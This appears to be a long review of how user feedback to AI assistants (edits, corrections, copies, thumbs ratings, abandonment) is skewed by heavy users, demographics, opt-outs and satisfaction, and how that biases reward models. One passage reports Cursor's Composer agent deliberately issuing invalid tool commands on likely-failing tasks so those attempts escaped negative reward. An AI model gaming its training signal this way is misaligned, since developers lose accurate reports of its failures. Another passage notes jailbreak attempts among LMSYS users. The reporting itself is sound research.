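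Some of those addresses were surely shared networks, but the filter probably removed many real heavy users as well. The most prolific fiction writers averaged about 775 conversations each, so most of them would have exceeded the limit. This may be why creative writing in the table is less common among WildChat's heavy users than among its light ones, even though a few people dominate the fiction subset. The overall difference between WildChat and Copilot is more reliable, because comparing the full logs does not require matching conversations to individual users.

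Some of WildChat's heaviest "users" may not be people typing. In the full version of the log, 39% of conversations begin with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. One such template, which asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, accounts for 145,547 conversations. Most of the largest templates appear in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main WildChat analysis at that point.

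### Accepting, rejecting and editing suggestions

Code editors collect reactions much faster than chat windows do. A chat user can read an answer and leave without giving any feedback, but a programmer who sees a suggested line of code either accepts it or keeps typing, and the editor records the choice. A person who codes all day can produce hundreds of these records. Writing tools also collect feedback from ordinary work, such as the corrections clinicians made to drafted medical notes in Jeong and colleagues' study.

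Cursor's Tab model is the best-documented case. It tries to predict a programmer's next change whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns the results into training. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

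0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore show a suggestion only when its predicted chance of being accepted is at least 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

The chance p is an average over suggestions, so people who see more suggestions have more influence on it. In an invented example, heavy users are 5% of programmers but see 80% of the suggestions of a certain kind. They accept 20% of them, while everyone else accepts 40%. The average over suggestions is 24%, just below the threshold, so a model that cannot distinguish the two groups will learn not to show these suggestions. The average over programmers is 39%, and most programmers would lose suggestions they would have accepted 40% of the time. If heavy users instead accepted more often than everyone else, light users would see suggestions they mostly reject.

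In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company and trained a model to predict which ones the developers would accept. A developer's own recent acceptance rate was the second most useful of the model's 12 inputs, after the version of the editing software. Without it, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.8%. This is a large loss because a model could have reached about 90% by always predicting rejection, as the developers rejected about nine suggestions in ten.

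Developers at this company therefore differed consistently in how readily they accepted suggestions. It is less clear whether the busiest developers accepted more or less. The number of suggestions a developer had received in the previous week was about the same for accepted and rejected suggestions. But accepted suggestions tended to go to developers with longer gaps between suggestions, so people who trigger the tool constantly may be choosier. Jiang and colleagues propose that frequent suggestions break developers' concentration. These results may not hold for other companies or tools, and the paper does not show how the suggestions were spread across the 113 developers.

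Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* describes the same kind of disagreement at a rival editor. In interviews, some users called a model too aggressive, while others said it wasn't bold enough. The company had chosen one level of aggressiveness for everyone until February 2026, when it began letting users set their own. The preferences of the busiest programmers therefore no longer have to determine what everyone else sees, though this helps only people who find the setting and change it.

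Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, invited 25 people at a research centre to try a coding assistant. Some tried it only once or twice, while nine used it enough to receive at least 50 suggestions each. The researchers used 2,318 recorded suggestions to train a filter that blocks suggestions a programmer seems unlikely to accept. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2% after they installed it, although the study had no control group. People who gave up after a day had almost no influence on the filter, and because programmers never see blocked suggestions, their reactions can't show when the filter was wrong to block one.

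Selection can also occur before live users see a model. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its Copilot coding assistant's suggested edits. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use these models in their daily work and send comments. The most promising candidates then handle a small percentage of live requests, and the company tracks how often users accept or hide the suggestions. Professional engineers at the two companies therefore influence which models reach live users.

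### Edits to longer pieces of work

Coding agents, which can change many files in response to one instruction, produce a different mix of signals. Cursor derives part of the reward for its agent model, Composer, from the edits the model makes. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because a discarded case could not earn a negative reward, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those attempts out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

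*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source programmers who chose to publish their logs. In the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. In Peng and colleagues' trial on WildChat, about 18% of follow-ups carried a clear verdict. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and people who publish their coding sessions are early adopters. But if these rates held in a mixed product where coding made up a tenth of the turns, coding would supply nearly a quarter of the reactions.

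Users do not always approve of the edits they keep. Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of the agent's code reached the final version in sessions where it wrote virtually everything, compared with 55.9% where the programmer and the agent both contributed. They note that the first group may have received better code or may simply have checked it less. The code written almost entirely by agents also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as the jointly written code. A developer who rewards edits for surviving could therefore give the largest rewards to the work that users checked least. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually everything rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months.

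### From activity to reactions

Most of the evidence on concentration measures activity in days, conversations or suggestions. To know who shapes the reward, a developer needs the number of reactions from each user, and no one appears to have published that figure for implicit feedback on an AI assistant. Cursor does not say in either of its accounts how its training data are divided among users, or whether it limits any one person's share.

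When a tool records a choice on every suggestion, someone who sees ten times as many suggestions leaves roughly ten times as many reactions. For chat assistants, heavy users' share of reactions has to be inferred from their activity. If everyone reacted at the same rate per conversation, the 2% of fiction users with 80% of the conversations would also supply 80% of the reactions. Their share would be higher if heavy users correct the assistant more often, as their more definite tasks and longer conversations suggest. It would be lower if they have learned what the assistant cannot do and no longer bother to complain.

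The closest published figures concern explicit ratings. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of the coding agent OpenHands for a rating of one to five stars each time it stopped work. Of more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people, 1,747 received a rating, or about 5%. These ratings came from nearly 1,000 people, only 12.75% of whom rated more than one session. The people who rated only once account for at most about 870 of the rated sessions, so roughly an eighth of the raters must have supplied the other half. Most of that eighth rated just two sessions, so a very small number of people supplied a great many ratings each.

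Users also sent more messages in rated sessions than in unrated ones. The difference was moderate, and it was the only sizeable one among the 15 features that Chen and colleagues compared. This fits the idea that more engaged people react more, but it doesn't show that the same holds for edits and corrections, which take no extra effort to record.

Researchers could do the equivalent count for implicit feedback with existing data. WildChat is public, and several teams have classified its follow-up messages. Grouping those labels by hashed IP address would give a first estimate of reactions per user, although an address doesn't reliably identify one person. Companies with user accounts could do the count far more accurately.

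## Demographic groups, account types and consent

Even an exact count of reactions per user would not show what kinds of people supply the most feedback. That depends on who uses an assistant, whose logs its developer may train on, and who reacts. For ChatGPT, there is good, recent evidence on who uses it, but much less on the other two factors.

### Who uses assistants

Chatterji and colleagues found that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, and that its users had changed a great deal in less than three years. OpenAI does not ask for users' gender, so researchers infer it from first names. In early 2023, about 80% of weekly users had typically masculine names, according to Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025), which interviewed one of the study's co-authors. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the share with typically feminine names as 37% in January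 2024 and 52% in July 2025. These shares exclude users whose names do not clearly indicate one gender. In the usage data it now publishes regularly, OpenAI counts a name only if more than 95% of people with it are the same gender.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 people with feminine names accounted for most ChatGPT use worldwide, but the balance varies widely by country. Feminine names have the largest lead in countries such as Brazil and Poland, and masculine names have the largest lead in countries such as Pakistan and Mali. In the United States, Park's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) found that similar shares of men and women now use chatbots but that men use them more often. American men would therefore have more weight in a reward model even if equal numbers of men and women used the chatbot, because each person's weight grows with the number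 of answers they receive.

A change in the mix of users matters for a model trained on older logs only if the groups want different things. The change in average approval equals the change in a group's share multiplied by the gap in approval between the groups. In an invented example, 60% of users with masculine names and 40% of those with feminine names prefer style A, and everyone reacts equally often. The share of reactions favouring A would then fall from 56% with the early 2023 mix to 49.6% with the July 2025 mix. That is a drop of only 6.4 points, although the share of feminine names rose by 32 points.

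Training can magnify a shift of this size. Under the objective described earlier, with β = 0.5, the assistant would choose A 62% of the time with the older logs and 49% with the newer ones. With β = 0.1, the figures would be 92% and 46%. The size of the real effect is unknown, because none of the usage data shows whether men and women prefer different answers. A developer who pools all its logs is partly protected, because use has grown so quickly that recent conversations outnumber old ones. The risk is greater with a fixed public dataset, or with a reward model that a developer trains once and keeps using.

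Age differences have narrowed more slowly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of US adults who use ChatGPT:

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

The gap in ChatGPT use between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 29 percentage points in 2023 to 42 in 2026. But young adults went from being about eight times as likely as people over 65 to use ChatGPT to about three times as likely. This ratio matters more for training data than the gap does, because it determines how over-represented young adults are among users. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, so the most recent change is less certain.

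Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in the 2025 study, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the most messages, though older users were gaining. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that by the summer, the over-35s' share had risen over the previous year in nearly every country, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. OpenAI's age figures cover only adults who stated their age, so they don't measure how much teenagers use the product.

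Groups that adopt an assistant late may have less weight in the feedback at first, even after they join. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than when they started, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure and Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that Copilot users narrowed their use over time can both hold, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a number that can only rise, while Hicke and Tomlinson compared what people did early and late.

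The geography of use has changed too. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income countries. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Research datasets lag well behind this change. Peng and colleagues' filter, which kept only English and Chinese, would discard conversations in all three languages.

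Users' education and occupation are harder to determine, because the published figures describe what each group does with ChatGPT, not how many users belong to it. Chatterji and colleagues found that 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree concerned work, compared with 46% for those with a bachelor's degree and 48% for those with some graduate education. Differences in users' other characteristics explained roughly half of this gap. Work messages were most common among people in computer-related jobs, at 57%. Reactions to work tasks will therefore come disproportionately from educated professionals, even if people of every background use the assistant. Work's share of messages on personal accounts also fell from nearly half in mid-2024 to under 30% a year later.

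The evidence above concerns only ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, while 24% used Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 6% Anthropic's Claude. About half used no chatbot. An assistant with a small following may attract quite different people, so its developer cannot assume that ChatGPT's mix of users applies.

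### Whose conversations a developer may use

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among the company's data sources and states that users can opt out of having their content used for training. Users are therefore included by default. Other companies may have different rules, and a company that asked people to opt in would probably get a smaller and less typical group.

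A user who has opted out of sharing data has no weight in the reward model, however often they correct the assistant, while one who reacts to one answer in a thousand still has a small weight. Suppose that a tenth of an assistant's users handle confidential material, such as patients' records or legal papers. If half of them opt out, and a tenth of everyone else does, the share of usable logs from users with confidential material falls from 10% to 5.8%. The developer could give more weight to the half who remain, but they may not represent those who opted out. They may have less sensitive work, or may never have opened the settings.

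Public data do not show which ChatGPT users opt out of training. OpenAI regularly publishes user statistics called Signals, and OpenAI (2026) says that these exclude people who have opted out and users who say they are under 18. The 16 data files in the first release break messages down by age, type of name, topic, country and type of plan, but none gives the number of people excluded. The exclusion makes the figures more useful for studying training data, because they describe people whose conversations OpenAI may use. However, no one outside the company can compare these people with those who opted out.

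In Park's survey, women in the United States were more sceptical than men about AI's effect on their lives. If sceptical people opt out more often, women would be under-represented in the usable logs even where they use assistants as much as men do. This is only a hypothesis, because the survey covered attitudes to AI and not privacy settings.

Signals covers ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves. It excludes OpenAI's products for businesses and schools, as well as Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, the figures therefore probably understate business and technical use. An account's exclusion from these statistics does not prove that OpenAI also excludes it from training. But if a developer trained only on personal accounts, it would learn about office work mainly from freelancers, people at small firms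 and employees whose companies had not bought accounts for them.

Selection by account can also remove users in large groups, because a single decision by an employer or university can exclude thousands of people in the same line of work or age group. The mix of users can shift without anyone changing their mind about privacy. OpenAI, for example, thinks Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ordinary ChatGPT. If so, the chat product's logs will contain fewer and fewer programmers at work, and those who remain may be the less committed ones.

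Many people also use a model through another company's product, which connects to the model over an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). A travel company that builds a booking assistant this way can see which itineraries its customers change. The model's developer receives the requests but does not see what customers do with the answers unless the travel company shares that information. Otherwise, the only implicit feedback the developer gets from these customers is in their later messages, regardless of its policy on training.

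Companies train on what people submit through feedback buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of non-factual answers, together with other comparison data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. A developer therefore has to decide what happens when someone who has opted out presses thumbs-down.

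If pressing the feedback button makes a conversation usable even though the user has opted out, that user enters the data only when they choose to rate a response, and their ordinary edits and corrections are left out. Explicit feedback would then come from all users but implicit feedback only from those who had not opted out, so a developer who checked one against the other would be comparing two different populations. If the opt-out also covers the button, the populations match, but the developer loses complaints that the user presumably wanted someone to read.

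### Who reacts

Cooper and Zafiroglu ran the most detailed survey of people who give feedback to an assistant. In May 2023 they advertised a questionnaire on their own social media accounts, on forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, and on a Discord server about ChatGPT. To reach people outside those circles, they also paid respondents through Prolific, a research recruitment site, after asking whether they used chatbots and gave feedback. They got 526 usable responses.

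More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. About 41% had used tools for AI, machine learning or data science before ChatGPT, and 21% worked or had worked in those fields. Over half lived in continental Europe, compared with 4.5% in North America and 1.8% in Asia.

ChatGPT's users were mostly men at the time. About 80% had masculine names in early 2023 and 63% in January 2024, so a survey in which 63% of respondents are men is what one would expect if men and women gave feedback equally often. The recruitment could also have produced the skew by itself, since people who read programming forums are disproportionately likely to be male and technically trained. It also selected people partly for the behaviour that the survey set out to study. The survey is therefore weak evidence that young men give most of the feedback, and Cooper and Zafiroglu say that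 the sample does not statistically represent ChatGPT's users or even those who give feedback.

The reported rates of feedback need the same caution. In the survey, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 53% of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The developers in Nam and colleagues' logs clicked far less often. Most of the gap probably comes from the screening, though people may also overestimate how often they press a button.

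Comparisons within the sample are more informative, though the recruitment may distort them too. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating. The association was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, but it remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Age and gender showed no clear association with thumbs ratings (0.06 and 0.08). People who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. There were hints of differences by age and gender in who rated a regenerated answer, but these were not significant after the correction.

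This pattern fits the previous section's account of heavy users, in which activity predicts reactions. It also suggests that, for the simplest buttons, demographic groups may differ in reactions mostly because some use the assistant more. However, each test included fewer than 500 people, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference in how readily groups react.

Respondents who wrote comments said their most common reason was to contribute to the development of AI, followed by giving feedback on their own particular use, reporting a fault and suggesting improvements. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons. A developer who relies on such comments will hear much more about bugs than about whether answers were fair, even if many users care about fairness.

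Only 78 respondents explained why they had given no feedback:

| Reason for giving no feedback | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 27 |
| Lacked time or interest | 21 |
| Were satisfied and felt no need | 17 |
| Did not know how | 7 |
| Were dissatisfied but thought feedback would not help | 1 |
| Other | 5 |

The questionnaire answers show that people give no feedback for different reasons. Nearly half of these people either had not noticed the feature or did not know how to use it, so their silence carries little information about the answers they received from ChatGPT. The single dissatisfied respondent is weak evidence that dissatisfied users are rare, because someone who had given up on ChatGPT would be unlikely to visit a forum about it and fill in a questionnaire.

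### Evidence from other software

Researchers have studied demographic differences in feedback more directly for ordinary software. In *Voice of the Users* (2020), Tizard, Rietz and Blincoe asked 1,040 people whether they had ever written about software on app stores, product forums or social media. About 31% had done so on at least one.

| Share who had written feedback | App stores | Product forums | Social media |
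|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20.3% | 18.0% | 8.2% |
| Women | 14.5% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Have worked in software | 27.5% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| Have not | 16.3% | 12.2% | 6.0% |
| Use a computer more than 8 hours a day | 21.8% | 23.6% | 9.1% |
| Use a computer 1–4 hours a day | 15.1% | 9.4% | 6.0% |

Men wrote more feedback than women in app stores and forums, but the difference on social media was not statistically significant. Software workers wrote significantly more on all three. The comparisons don't control for other characteristics, so some of the gender gap may be due to more men having software jobs. People aged 35 to 44 wrote the most on every channel, which would not favour the young adults who dominate ChatGPT's traffic, but the sample included only 50 people in the 35 to 44 group.

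This survey also had selection problems. Tizard and colleagues recruited through Facebook and Twitter, a volunteer pool at a German university, and paper forms in Auckland, and they offered a prize draw as an incentive. About 62% of respondents were students, and 55% were aged 18 to 24. The researchers do not claim the results hold outside their sample.

They do cite one study of actual reviews. Guzman and colleagues estimated the gender of reviewers on Apple's app store from their usernames and found that men wrote 57% of the reviews overall. Men wrote 83% in India, while women wrote 67% in Australia. Since the gap can reverse between countries, developers should not treat it as a fixed trait of men and women. The study also found no significant gender differences in the ratings or content of the reviews, so the imbalance may have done little to distort the average rating.

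Asking users for a rating can bring in many who would never volunteer one, though requests work less well when the task takes more effort. About 52% of Tizard and colleagues' respondents had given an app a star rating, and two thirds of those had done so only when the app asked. 18% had written a review, and just under a third of those had done so only when asked.

### Which differences are documented for assistants

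| Characteristic | Who uses assistants | Who gives explicit feedback to assistants | Who writes feedback on other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Mostly men in 2023; near parity on ChatGPT by 2025 | No clear difference in thumbs ratings | Men more than women on app stores and forums |
| Age | Young adults use them most | No clear difference in thumbs ratings | Highest at 35–44, in a small group |
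| Technical background | No direct count of users | More written comments from people who had used AI tools | Software workers more on every channel |
| Amount of use | Varies widely | More thumbs ratings from daily users | More forum posts from heavy computer users |

Logs and large surveys support the differences in who uses assistants, but the evidence on who reacts comes from one small survey of ChatGPT users. The only clear gender gap in feedback comes from other software. If 52% of an assistant's users were women, and men and women reacted at the rates in the 2020 survey, women would make up about 44% of the people reacting under the app-store rates and 33% under the forum rates. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the old gender gap in use had persisted.

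There are good reasons to check it before applying it. Writing a public review takes effort and exposes the writer to strangers' replies, while editing a draft or asking for a correction is private and part of getting the work done. Neither survey measured this kind of implicit feedback. Developers are much better placed to measure it. OpenAI already publishes the share of messages by age and type of name, and could count regenerations and corrective follow-ups the same way.

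## Which good and bad experiences leave a signal

The example with 1,000 users assumed that people react to answers they like as readily as to answers they dislike. In practice the two rates differ, and which one is higher depends on the kind of reaction. A programmer who gets broken code has to correct the assistant to get working code, while one whose code runs copies it and moves on. A developer who trains on corrections will therefore mostly see users who got broken code, while one who trains on copies will mostly see users whose code ran.

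Suppose that a share s of answers satisfy users, that users react to those answers with propensity e_good, and that they react to the others with propensity e_bad. Among the recorded reactions,

good / bad = s / (1 − s) × e_good / e_bad.

Suppose three quarters of answers satisfy users, but users are six times as likely to react when dissatisfied. Two thirds of the recorded reactions will then be negative, and the assistant will appear to fail most of the time. Giving each user equal weight would not correct this, because each user reacts more often when dissatisfied. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself, even among people who are alike in every known respect.

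A constant imbalance would do little harm to a reward model, because it would shift the log-odds of approval by the same amount for every answer and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking goes wrong when e_good / e_bad differs between kinds of answer, for example when users complain about one fault but tolerate another.

### What users gain by reacting

According to psychological research cited in *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the time, thought and social downsides. Correcting an AI assistant can produce a better answer within seconds, but a thumbs-down leaves the bad answer on the screen, so it makes sense only to someone who is annoyed and believes the company will act on it. Copying an answer also provides feedback, but people do it because they want the text.

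Corrections should therefore over-represent failures and copies should over-represent successes. Thumbs could go either way, since neither button gives the user anything at once.

Every channel misses faults that users fail to notice. Nam and colleagues point out that a person may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users of a Meta chatbot gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of messages. The reasons they chose were mostly that the message was nonsensical (1.04% of all messages) or off topic (0.85%). Those faults are easy to spot, but users would probably miss a wrong date in a fluent paragraph and so not give it a thumbs-down.

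### Corrections in follow-up messages

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations, some from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous models. The table gives the share of messages that contained feedback on the previous answer.

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
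| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative and praise was rare, but this does not mean that assistants fail nine times in ten. The LMSYS rates are inflated because the conversations came from an earlier set that researchers had already found to contain feedback. Both columns also leave out everyone who never wrote a second message, and the lower rows include only people who were still working on something after several answers. Only 32 of the 74 LMSYS conversations reached a third message.

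Each frustrated user also leaves more records. In Nam and colleagues' data from Google, conversations with negative sentiment ran to about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. A single bad conversation can therefore count several times in training.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded what users think but don't type. It recruited 1,058 people through Prolific. Each person carried out two tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models and noted their reactions to its answers. The model did not receive these notes. Of the reactions, 72.2% were plain approval and 3.4% partial satisfaction. The rest were complaints about relevance (11.9%), presentation (6.4%) or scope (6.1%).

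Private approval rose from 67% early in a conversation to 79% late, while Liu and colleagues found feedback, mostly negative, in nearly all late messages. The difference probably comes from what each team counted. Jin and colleagues classed 57.0% of user messages as extending or building on the task and only 2.9% as retrying it, and users tended to extend the task whether or not they had liked the last answer. Liu and colleagues defined negative feedback more broadly, so some of the late messages they counted as negative may have come from satisfied users moving on to the next step. However, the Prolific participants were paid volunteers with ten minutes per task, and they may have continued after answers that would have made other people quit.

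Even among people who stayed, much of the dissatisfaction never appeared in their messages. Their private notes contained 1,000 instances of it, and their messages contained 450. One participant who wanted to learn the piano noted that the answers had too many bullet points and, at first, too much information. The participant's next message asked for advice on jazz and classical music and did not mention the format, so a developer reading the log would not learn that the bullet points were a problem.

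Differences in how often users react can distort a ranking. In a hypothetical case, short and long answers each satisfy 75% of users, and 2% of satisfied users react to either kind. Dissatisfied readers of a short answer often ask for more, so 12% of them react. Dissatisfied readers of a long answer skim it and move on, so only 2% react. Approval among users who react is then 33% for short answers and 75% for long ones, and a reward model trained on these reactions would learn to score long answers higher.

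The hidden complaints seem useful for training. Jin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on answers rewritten to address users' complaints. Its style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of how well models follow instructions, was 48.1% when the private notes guided the rewrites and 43.6% when users' messages did. Part of the gain may come from the notes containing more complaints than the messages.

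Automatic detection loses still more feedback. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to find feedback in conversations they had fully labelled. It found 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct.

### Praise

Liu and colleagues also scored the prompts that led to praise, with a rubric covering qualities such as specificity and complexity. In WildChat, these prompts had the highest average scores, which suggests that users were pleased when the model handled a demanding request. They had the lowest average scores in LMSYS, where many of the users giving praise were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its own safety rules, and praised it to get more answers of the same kind.

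Complaints in LMSYS also followed slightly worse prompts than average, but those in WildChat did not. In both logs, refusals made up less than 3% of answers whether users had praised, complained or done neither, so they explain little of the feedback. These comparisons used 1,000 automatically detected examples per group, so the detector's errors affect the results.

The researchers then trained two small models to imitate answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral-7B's score barely changed with LMSYS feedback (−19.0 to −18.8) but rose to 11.7 with WildChat feedback. This fits the idea that praise from people testing a model is a poor guide to quality, although the two logs differ in many other ways.

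### Copies

Users usually copy a response because they found something in it worth keeping, but the task also has to produce text they can use elsewhere. According to Chatterji and colleagues, practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Users routinely copy a draft email, for example, but have little reason to copy advice about a difficult colleague.

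Suppose an assistant handles equal numbers of writing tasks and requests for advice, and satisfies 75% of users in both. Satisfied users copy 40% of the drafts and 4% of the advice, and nobody copies an unsatisfactory answer. Overall, then, users copy 30% of drafts and 3% of advice. If the developer treats an answer that nobody copied as a failure, the reward model will learn a success rate ten times higher for writing than for advice.

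Comparing answers to the same prompt removes most of this gap, but it may still favour answers that are easy to copy. Someone who asks why a program crashes might learn more from an explanation but copy only the answer with a block of corrected code.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Published rates of explicit feedback look inconsistent partly because they use different units.

| Product | How often users rate | Share of ratings that are positive |
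|---|---|---|
| Google's internal coding assistant (2025) | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations | Not published |
| Meta's chatbot (2023) | 4.8% of messages, 19% of conversations, 31% of users | 54% |
| Grammar comments for English learners (2026) | About 3% of comments viewed | 92% |
| Claude (October and November 2024) | Not published | 76% and 73% |

The share of Meta's users who rated a message is at least ten times the 1–3% that Chang and colleagues cite from an earlier paper. The share of users depends heavily on how long researchers track them, because users who stay longer have more chances to click. The share of answers that get rated is closer to the propensity developers need.

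The 92% comes from *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), which studied a tool that comments on students' essays. Nearly half of the students never opened the grammar comments, so those who distrusted the tool could avoid it without leaving a dislike. Of the 259 students who rated a comment, 71 did so more than once, which means they supplied about 400 of the 588 ratings. The 92% therefore mostly describes a small group of willing users. Learners may also like a comment without being able to tell that it is wrong.

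The Claude ratings appear in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which warns that people who rate conversations are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from ordinary ones. The paper uses these ratings because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so selection also affects which conversations remain available for later study. The paper treats trends within the ratings as informative, which is reasonable as long as the mix of raters stays much the same.

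### Closing the window

When a user reads an answer and leaves, the log doesn't show whether the answer helped. Search engines had this problem first. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast on the results page and need nothing else, which search researchers call good abandonment. Developers commonly treated these searches as failures because the user didn't click on anything. An AI assistant puts its whole answer on the page, so good abandonment is probably the normal end of a short, successful conversation.

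Bad abandonment looks identical to good abandonment in the log. Suppose three people each send one prompt and get one reply. One asks how long to boil an egg and gets a good answer. Another asks whether a visa allows paid work, gets a vague reply and goes to a government website instead. The third gets a wrong answer to the visa question and believes it.

Jin and colleagues report that more than 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS consist of a single exchange. Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, which found feedback in 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations, or just under 4%. Since at most 40% of WildChat conversations have a second message, the rate is closer to 10% among those in which the user wrote again.

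Mouse movements could help separate the two kinds of abandonment. Chang and colleagues found that the mouse follows the eyes closely on long answers, because people have to scroll, so a developer could at least tell whether someone reached the end. But their participants had to ask at least three questions and stay for 90 seconds, so the data include nobody who left after one answer.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest negative predictors of continued engagement. A complaint can be the last feedback a developer receives from a user who then stops using the assistant.

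### Do unhappy users dominate the feedback?

Follow-up messages often support the common claim that feedback comes mostly from unhappy users, but those in ChatGPT are mostly positive. There are about seven negatives for every positive at Google and 15 for every positive in the LMSYS log. In ChatGPT, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Chatterji and colleagues measured satisfaction there by having a language model label each interaction good, bad or unknown from the user's next message, as Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains.

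This ratio is rough. The method depends on the user's next message, so it can't be used to rate the last answer in any conversation, whether that answer solved the problem or drove the user away. The labels are also hard to apply. On a validation set of 149 WildChat conversations, human annotators barely agreed about interaction quality (a kappa of 0.13). Kappa can be low partly because one label is much more common than the rest, but at 0.13 the labels still depend a great deal on the annotator's judgment. Users' direct feedback gives the method some support. A passage of the study quoted in National Review reports that requests for information or advice scored higher than other messages on both the classifier and direct feedback.

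The formula from the start of this section shows how much the channels differ. The last column assumes that users in every product are satisfied with three quarters of answers, which is close to the share of private reactions in Jin and colleagues' study that showed at least partial satisfaction.

| Signal | Good : bad | Who would be more likely to leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups in LMSYS | 1 : 15 | Dissatisfied users, by 45 times |
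| Follow-ups at Google | 1 : 7 | Dissatisfied users, by 21 times |
| Thumbs on Meta's chatbot | 1.2 : 1 | Dissatisfied users, by 2.5 times |
| Thumbs on Claude, October 2024 | 3.1 : 1 | Neither |
| Follow-ups in ChatGPT | More than 4 : 1 | Satisfied users, by at least 1.3 times |
| Ratings of grammar comments | 12 : 1 | Satisfied users, by 4 times |

The products surely differ in quality, so these figures are not estimates of users' real tendencies to leave feedback. Meta's 2023 chatbot may have given worse answers than Claude did a year later. A developer who sees only the recorded ratio cannot tell whether it reflects a good assistant or users who seldom complain.

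Part of the contrast between Google and ChatGPT comes from what users talk about. Google's assistant handles only technical work, and technical help had one of the lowest ratios of good to bad interactions in ChatGPT. Self-expression had the highest, at seven to one. The definitions also matter, because a search for positive or negative wording misses satisfaction that a classifier infers from context.

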